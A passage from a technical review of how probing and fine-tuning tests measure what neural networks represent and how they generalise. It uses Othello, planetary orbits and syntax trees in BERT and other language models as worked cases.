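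The average is low when a probe specification is too simple or too flexible. Suppose four inputs have yes-or-no labels and each possible probe gives definite answers. If a specification allows only two labellings, equally likely, and one of them is correct, the evidence is 1/2. If it allows all 16 labellings with equal probability, the evidence is 1/16. If it cannot produce the correct labelling, the evidence is zero. A good representation lets a simple specification include the correct labelling.

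The evidence is closely related to description length. By the chain rule of probability,

−log₂ *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where every term is also conditional on *h* and *P*. The right-hand side is the length of an online code in which the probe updates its beliefs after every label. The main practical difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation, where most comparisons use the same probe throughout.

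This changes how some representations rank. In tests on words in six languages, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, had a better inductive bias than multilingual BERT for tense. BERT was better for grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText was better for all the word-level tasks. Immer and colleagues suggest this is because Turkish builds words from many meaningful parts and fastText builds vectors from pieces of words. BERT was better at identifying the grammatical relation between two words in every language. Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish result was puzzling as a measure of information, but it makes sense as a measure of how easily a probe learns the feature.

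The best probe was usually nonlinear for these tasks, except with random vectors. Even linear probes on BERT overfitted when regularisation was too weak.

Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and present this as a solution to the problem of high random baselines. But their random representations were either fresh noise for every token or an arbitrary vector for each word. Neither is the output of an untrained network, and that output preserves much of the input, so the result does not show how an untrained network would score on model evidence.

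High evidence for a feature means that the representation suits a task in which that feature is the label. It does not by itself show that a learner would choose the feature over a rival. The same formula can answer that question, though. Suppose the training labels *y* fit both colour and shape, and let *c* and *s* be the labels that the colour rule and the shape rule give to the remaining objects. For a probe that learns by Bayes' rule,

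*p*(*c* | *y*) / *p*(*s* | *y*) = *p*(*y*, *c*) / *p*(*y*, *s*).

The left side is the odds that the probe will extend the ambiguous data by colour rather than by shape. The right side is the ratio of the evidence for a complete labelling by colour to the evidence for a complete labelling by shape. So one could measure this preference by computing the evidence for two features on the same inputs. Immer and colleagues instead hold the feature fixed and compare representations.

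### Fine-tuning on many random tasks

Vafa and colleagues designed a test that, unlike a comparison of two features, doesn't require choosing a rival feature. It starts with a postulated state, a description of each input that is supposed to contain everything relevant. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. If the pretrained network has an inductive bias towards the board, then after further training on a few examples it should make similar predictions for different lists that produce the same board.

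The simplest version, for a limited number of states and yes-or-no outputs, works like this:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. All inputs with the same state get the same label.
2. Draw a small set of labelled inputs. Vafa and colleagues used 100.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on this set.
4. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed collection of other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the pretrained network. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times.
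6. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

No prediction about a new state is wrong here, because its label was random. The test measures only whether the predictions follow the state. Write *m*(*x*) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction and φ(*x*) for the state of input *x*. The two scores are

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)),

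where the probabilities run over pairs of inputs and over the random datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, by giving inputs with the same state the same prediction. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by giving inputs with different states different predictions.

The picture example has four inputs: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. The postulated state is colour. There are four ways to label the two colours, and each fine-tuning set contains only the red circle and the blue square. The table shows the predictions of a network that generalises by colour and one that generalises by shape, with the inputs in the order above.

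| Labels for red and blue | Colour network | Shape network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The colour network always gives the two red objects the same prediction, and likewise the two blue ones, so its R-IB is 1. The shape network does so in only two of the four cases, so its R-IB is 0.5, the same as flipping a coin for each object.

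For pairs of different colours, the colour network's predictions differ in two of the four cases, so its D-IB is 0.5. This is the best possible value, because two colours get the same random label half the time. The shape network never distinguishes the two circles or the two squares. It distinguishes the two pairs that differ in both colour and shape half the time, so its D-IB is 0.25.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Mapping an R-IB of 0.5 to 0 and a D-IB of 0.5 to 1 gives the colour network 1 on both scores, and the shape network 0 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB. Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 respects every state perfectly without distinguishing between any of them. If one takes shape as the state instead, the two networks swap scores, although their predictions have not changed.

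### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured the average squared difference between predictions instead of their agreement, and compared the network with an oracle that received the true state.

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions extremely well, with an *R*² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

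They then fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. By this measure, the transformer had little inductive bias towards the Newtonian state.

A more concrete test used gravitational force. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search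 recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of a simple oracle that was given the true state.

The oracle had an advantage, because the path of a light planet reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In an experiment on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1 so that its mass no longer mattered, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends noticeably on both masses. The recovered formula was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which at least makes the force weaken with distance but is not Newton's law.

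So a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not generalise according to Newton's law when it was fine-tuned on limited data about forces. This is good evidence about the outcome of this kind of fine-tuning, but it does not show that the network contained no information about forces.

### The Othello board

Othello provides the clearest contrast between a decodable state and an inductive bias. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A network that sees only the moves has to work out these flips, or find some substitute, to predict which moves are legal.

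*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested linear probes on OthelloGPT, a transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal moves. A linear probe identified whether a square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's with an accuracy of 0.986. When the labels were black, white and empty, accuracy was 0.745, worse than a baseline that ignored all flips. The network represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is, so a researcher who probed only for colour would have greatly underestimated what was linearly decodable.

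*MetaOthello* (2026) also found that linear probes could read the board accurately in networks trained on several variants of the game. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work showed that changing the representation along the probe's directions changes the network's moves.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on 20 million games and applied their test to them, treating the complete board as the state. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. For comparison, they fine-tuned untrained networks in the same way.

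| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (a simple recurrent network) | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba (a newer recurrent design) | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. In the other architectures, it raised R-IB and lowered D-IB. A high D-IB can be misleading. The untrained RNN had a high D-IB because its predictions were nearly unrelated even for inputs with the same board, so they also differed for inputs with different boards.

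A board can be decodable, and even guide the choice of moves, without determining how the network generalises on a new task. The representation also contains other information, such as the order of the moves. A probe trained on thousands of labelled boards learns to ignore this other information because it is irrelevant to the board. Fine-tuning the network on 100 examples provides much less evidence that it is irrelevant.

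The contrast is less clear than it looks, however, because the probing and fine-tuning results come from different networks and cover different inputs. The high decodability scores cover whole games, whereas Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of the same moves. They chose these openings because, in randomly drawn games, two lists of moves that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could have scored well just by detecting that.

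The random tasks are also unusual in that two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to get different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents every square perfectly may still make the same prediction for two similar boards, since their representations are close together. That would lower its D-IB even though the board guides its predictions. R-IB is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares only inputs with identical boards.

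Other results from the same study suggest that pretraining taught the networks something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to predict three simple properties of the board, and pretraining improved accuracy on every property in every architecture. The pretrained transformer correctly predicted which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer without pretraining. Such properties depend on counts of discs, which should be easy to compute from a representation that has a separate direction for each square. The pretrained transformer may therefore favour simple functions of the board but not arbitrary ones.

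Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on their test also transferred better to these three properties. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report unsigned correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance. Recomputing the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. The sizes match the reported ones, but the negative sign means that a higher ratio went with worse transfer. The untrained RNN has a large influence because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while every other network's ratio is below 5. A higher R-IB on its own does go with better transfer, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so these results support using R-IB to predict transfer, but not the combined ratio.

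### How much depends on the fine-tuning recipe

The representation's bias depends on both the pretrained weights and the procedure that trains them further. The results for Othello changed considerably when Vafa and colleagues changed the number of labelled examples. The table gives the scores of the pretrained transformer.

| Fine-tuning examples | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
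| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

With few examples, the copies made similar predictions for most inputs, whether or not the boards were the same. With more examples, their predictions differed for more inputs with different boards, but also for more inputs with the same board. The number of training steps mattered less for the transformer. Its R-IB fell from 0.775 after 10 steps to 0.714 after 500, while the RNN's fell from 0.759 to 0.550. The LSTM ranked first by R-IB after 10 steps, and the transformer ranked first after 500.

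A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without the training recipe. The untrained baseline should be tested under the same variations, because a gap between pretrained and untrained networks at 100 examples might shrink or reverse at 500. Lovering and colleagues encountered a similar problem with T5, which needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained language models. They suspect this was because they gave it a new output layer for classification, whereas T5 was originally trained to take text as input and produce text as output.

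Fine-tuning can also damage what it is meant to reveal, as Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They studied networks trained to predict fluid flows and orbits. Simple linear probes on the frozen networks recovered physical quantities, such as the inverse-square relation between force and distance, with correlations above 0.90 under conditions unlike those in training. Evaluations that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Internò and colleagues conclude that low-capacity probes show more accurately what a network has learned about physics.

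Their objection is sound if the question is what information the pretrained network contains, because failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the information was absent beforehand. But a successful probe does not show how the network would generalise on a new task, because the probe is trained on labels that specify which relation to find. For a developer who plans to fine-tune the network, it matters if fine-tuning destroys the structure that a probe found. A developer who plans to keep the network frozen and train only a small classifier on top should run the random-task test that way, since the two training methods may favour different generalisations.

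### How much depends on the postulated state

A low score on Vafa and colleagues' test means that the network does not generalise by the state the researcher chose, but it may generalise by a different one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify the state is a limitation, and they tested one alternative for Othello. Predicting legal moves does not require the exact board, since different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks might treat such boards as equivalent.

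They split D-IB accordingly. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. All five architectures showed a gap in the same direction. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves. This fits the idea that pretraining favours whatever distinguishes legal from illegal moves. But boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could account for part of the gap in D-IB.

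In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) challenge the orbit result more directly by examining the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token's vector started out random, so at the start of training the vectors didn't reflect which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. After training, a linear fit recovered the coordinates from the vectors with an *R*² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot compute distances reliably, let alone forces, though they note that the map could in principle be stored in a nonlinear form.

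They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. When the network had 100 past positions, linear probes could read the geometry of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998), but could read force less precisely (*R*² about 0.9). When the network had only the two latest positions, the *R*² was about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

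Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who explained them by forces. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately. A test that postulates Newton's state could give a Keplerian network a low score even though the network has a compact and accurate description of orbits. Running Vafa and colleagues' test with both Newton's state and Kepler's, then comparing the scores, would be more informative.

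The number of past positions a network receives is part of its architecture, so this experiment shows that the learner affects which description of the data becomes easy to read. It does not show that the Newtonian network would generalise by Newton's law on a new task, because Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not train the network further. Force is also easy to read from that network for a simpler reason. Two successive positions show roughly how a planet is moving, but predicting the next one accurately also requires the planet's acceleration. In these simulations the central mass was always the same, and acceleration is proportional to force. A network restricted to two positions therefore has to compute something very close to force to do its original task well, whatever it would learn if the data and architecture allowed other solutions.

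## A worked case: syntax trees in language models

A linear probe can recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT, although BERT never saw a grammatical analysis in training. Linguists draw this structure as a tree in which every word except one attaches to the word it depends on, as a subject does to its verb. This is one of the best-known findings in probing, and it makes a good test case because later researchers have tracked syntactic structure through training, changed the training data, and suppressed a model's attention to syntax during training.

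### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They measure the distance between two words as the number of links between them in the syntax tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that introduces the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "was" is one link from "chef" but four from "store", the word right before it.

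Hewitt and Manning look for a matrix *B* that makes the squared length of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) match the tree distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between words *i* and *j*. Fitting the probe means minimising

Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |,

where the first sum runs over sentences, the second over pairs of words in a sentence, and |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. The same *B* has to work for every sentence. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, one connects all the words in the way that makes the total distance smallest.

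Suppose a network represents the four words of "Keys to cabinets rust" by these invented vectors:

- keys: (0, 0, 0, 2)
- to: (1, 0, 0, −3)
- cabinets: (1, 1, 0, 2)
- rust: (0, 0, 1, −1)

The fourth entry is unrelated to grammar and might reflect whether the word names an object. Let *B* keep only the first three entries. The vectors for "cabinets" and "rust" differ by (1, 1, −1, 3), which has a squared length of 12. Applying *B* to this difference gives (1, 1, −1), which has a squared length of 3, equal to the tree distance.

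| Pair | Positions apart | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| cabinets, rust | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| to, rust | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| keys, rust | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

After *B* is applied, the three pairs at distance 1 are exactly the links of the tree. Without *B*, the shortest connections would be keys–cabinets, to–rust and keys–rust, and only the last is correct. Linking each word to the next would get two of the three links right.

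Squared distances can match the tree exactly. If every link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances cannot match a tree in which three words attach to the same word, because each of the three would have to lie directly across that word from the other two.

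Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They scored it by the share of true links it recovered and by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Representation | Links recovered | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, which ignore context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same embeddings after a random LSTM layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
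| ELMo's first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

*B* needed no more than 64 to 128 rows, although the vectors have 1,024 entries. Researchers still use the method with little change. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, follows the same protocol with 64 rows.

The baselines matter as much as the high scores. Nearly half of the links join neighbouring words, so a representation that encodes only word order could score about 49%. The random LSTM layer scores almost 60%, and ELMo's trained layer scores 17 percentage points higher. As in Voita and Titov's comparison, the random baseline keeps ELMo's trained embeddings, so the difference measures only what training the contextual layer contributed. The results include no untrained baseline for BERT.

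### Hierarchy or co-occurrence?

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* cautions that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract. Hewitt and Manning's scores therefore don't show whether language models are biased towards hierarchical structure. Such a bias would mean that training tends to produce a model that follows the tree even when a rule about word order fits the data equally well.

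Saphra's "football match" example in The Gradient suggests a rival explanation. Words close together in the syntax tree also tend to occur together in text, so a network that learned only which words occur together could place many words roughly where the tree would.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined where structural probes succeed and fail on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately than the raw representations or a baseline that linked neighbouring words, but they were biased towards linking words that are close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", placing three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels down in the tree, the probes did about as well as the raw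 representations.

The predictability of each word from its context made little difference. This is some evidence against the co-occurrence explanation, but a word can be surprising in its context and still belong to a familiar pair. Nonsense sentences with normal grammar are a more direct test, because invented words have not occurred together before. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes failed to generalise to such sentences, which suggests they relied partly on familiar words.

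In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored the probe separately for each type of grammatical link in five models. The probe did best on links within fixed expressions and between a passive verb and its auxiliary, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". The frequency of a link type did not explain these differences. Most of the variation depended on how far apart the linked words usually were and how varied the words at the upper end of the link were. If familiarity helps the probe, we would expect it to do well on fixed expressions, as it did.

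Vigneaux and colleagues also repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. None of their results held for that model. Shuffling preserves which words share a sentence, so co-occurrence within a sentence cannot produce the pattern by itself. But shuffling also breaks up pairs such as "football match", so this test cannot rule out that the pattern comes from words that are often neighbours.

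### Long dependencies from short phrases

Saphra thinks the history of training gives better grounds for calling some language models hierarchical. Early in training, these models encode mostly local information. They also learn long dependencies more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases (Saphra and Lopez, 2020, *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*).

They first measured how strongly an LSTM combines two words, *A* and *B*. An approximation method splits the network's state into the contributions of different words, and the measure is

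DI(*A*, *B*) = ‖*h*_AB − (*h*_A + *h*_B)‖ / ‖*h*_AB‖,

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the separate contributions of the two words and *h*_AB is their joint contribution. The result is 0 if the separate contributions simply add up. In English sentences, words closer together in the tree generally interacted more strongly, even among pairs the same number of words apart. Plain nearness therefore cannot explain the pattern, although frequent co-occurrence still might.

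To study how an LSTM learns, Saphra and Lopez created artificial data with a rule like "either … or". They generated a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted an opening symbol that was always followed by a closing symbol a fixed number of places later. Between the two symbols they placed phrases from a list of 100, using each phrase ten times. In one version of the data, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the LSTM could learn it separately.

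With familiar phrases, the LSTM learned to predict the closing symbol sooner than the other LSTM did, but it failed to predict the symbol reliably when the test used new phrases. It had learned a connection between the opening and closing symbols, but had tied it closely to the phrases in between. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short sequences as scaffolding for longer ones.

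They acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of the speed-up, which is that unfamiliar phrases produce large errors that can obscure the signal about the long-distance rule. The strong interaction between the opening symbol and the familiar phrase is better evidence for their account. But this evidence supports a bias towards building on familiar pieces, and here that bias made the long-distance rule less general. It also means that co-occurrence and hierarchy need not be competing explanations, since a network could build larger structures from frequent short phrases.

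### Two rules for the same sentences

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* tested hierarchical bias directly, using a tense task whose training data fit both a rule based on the syntax tree and one based on word order. It found that transformers matched the verb to the nearest noun. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) got a different result by training for longer in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They used that task and another, turning a statement into a question. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows the tree moves the main auxiliary and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that follows word order moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

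Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each depth. Accuracy on sentences like those in training levelled off early. If they had stopped training then, average accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules would have been below 50% on both tasks, but it kept rising long afterwards. The average reached 80% on tasks where earlier studies had reported less than 20%. Very shallow and very deep models rarely or never showed this late improvement.

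They also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each model did, and compared the best-fitting trees with the correct syntax. All the models developed trees close to the correct ones, including models that never generalised by the hierarchical rule. This is the strongest reason here not to infer bias from decodable structure. Although this measure is not the structural probe, it shows that finding syntax trees in a model would not have revealed which rule the model followed.

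Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found, in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, that much of the hierarchical bias that longer training seems to reveal comes from the data. Alongside the question task, the model learns to repeat statements. The questions in the training set fit both rules, but the statements can include centre-embedded sentences, where a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". To predict the words of such sentences, a model has to keep track of two subjects and their verbs, which is easier with a tree than with word order.

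Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained models from 50 random seeds on each dataset. Every model was perfect on sentences like those in training. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule for questions, even when the data included other statements. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

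In the tense task, centre-embedded sentences can fit both rules if the nouns before the verb agree in number. The outcome still depended on the proportion of such sentences in the data. When they made up 5%, most seeds did worse than chance on new sentences of the simpler kind, where agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form. As the proportion rose towards 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds. A learner can therefore prefer different rules on two datasets even when both datasets fit both rules, so describing its bias as a fixed preference for trees or for word order is misleading.

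Training on mixed data made some runs switch back and forth between the rules, even while their training loss and their accuracy on familiar sentence types stayed steady. In the question task, the stable runs all ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules, and with some mixtures different seeds settled on opposite rules.

The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With fewer than five different trees among the centre-embedded statements, models memorised the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements had the simpler structure, greater variety in the remaining 1% led models to settle on the word-order rule instead.

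The models were small, with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger ones. The training objective may matter too. They cite work by Ahuja and colleagues, who found that models generalised hierarchically only when trained to predict text.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

Interventions on finished models have not settled whether BERT needs the syntax that probes find. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical relations from BERT's representations, but removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened during training instead in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from other words. Some of BERT's attention heads, units that each do this separately, specialise in particular grammatical links, such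 as the one between a verb and its object.

In three ordinary training runs, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, alongside a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Scores rose soon afterwards on BLiMP, a grammar test in which the model must give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

To test whether the grammar depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

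*L* = *L*_words + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

Here *L*_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP |
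|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training lowered the grammar score. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss even more but left the grammar score unchanged. The penalised models still kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over chance, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar.

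Penalizing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, which suggests that it competes with another useful strategy. The benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing syntactic attention for much longer prevented the usual abrupt rise. BERT readily learns syntactic attention from ordinary English, but every run used the same text, so the experiment cannot separate the learner's bias from the data's influence.

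### The same starting weights, different strategies

A pretrained model's bias may not lead to a single outcome either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on natural language inference. The random seed determined only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Saphra's account of models that fell into clusters is based on this study.

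Juneja and colleagues found the clusters by blending the weights of two models in varying proportions and checking whether the blends had higher loss. The loss rose much less when both models came from the same cluster. Twelve models formed a cluster that seemed to ignore syntax and treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. On ordinary test pairs, they averaged 83.9% accuracy and the rest 84.4%. On pairs where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but does not follow from it, the twelve averaged 9.6% and the others 30.1%. Chance is 50%, so even the models that were sensitive to syntax often relied on word overlap.

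All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so any probe of those weights would have given the same score for every run. At best, it could have indicated how often each strategy would result, not which one a given run would produce. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did significantly better on the difficult pairs. This suggests that pretraining influences the representation's bias, although RoBERTa's training differs in other ways too.

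### A verdict on each claim

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, found that they detect syntactic information at similar rates across different areas of grammar. There is therefore little dispute left about whether syntax is decodable. The other three claims depend on a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax trees are decodable | Yes, though less well for distant words and deep nesting | Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5% of links from BERT, compared with 48.9% from word order alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues found the weak spots. |
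| Models use syntactic structure | Partly. It is still open whether they use the directions that the structural probe finds. | Suppressing syntactic attention lowered grammar scores in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. But *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found that syntax probes do not predict scores on such tests, and it made no interventions. |
| The learner favours hierarchical rules | Not in general. The preference varies with depth, length of training and the sentences in the data. | Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds trained by Qin and colleagues learned the hierarchical rule for questions. Some models trained by Murty and colleagues contained good trees and still did not generalise by them. |
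| The data favour hierarchical rules | Yes in small controlled experiments, and plausibly in ordinary English, which contains centre-embedded sentences | Qin and colleagues kept the learner the same and changed which rule it learned by changing the sentences. |
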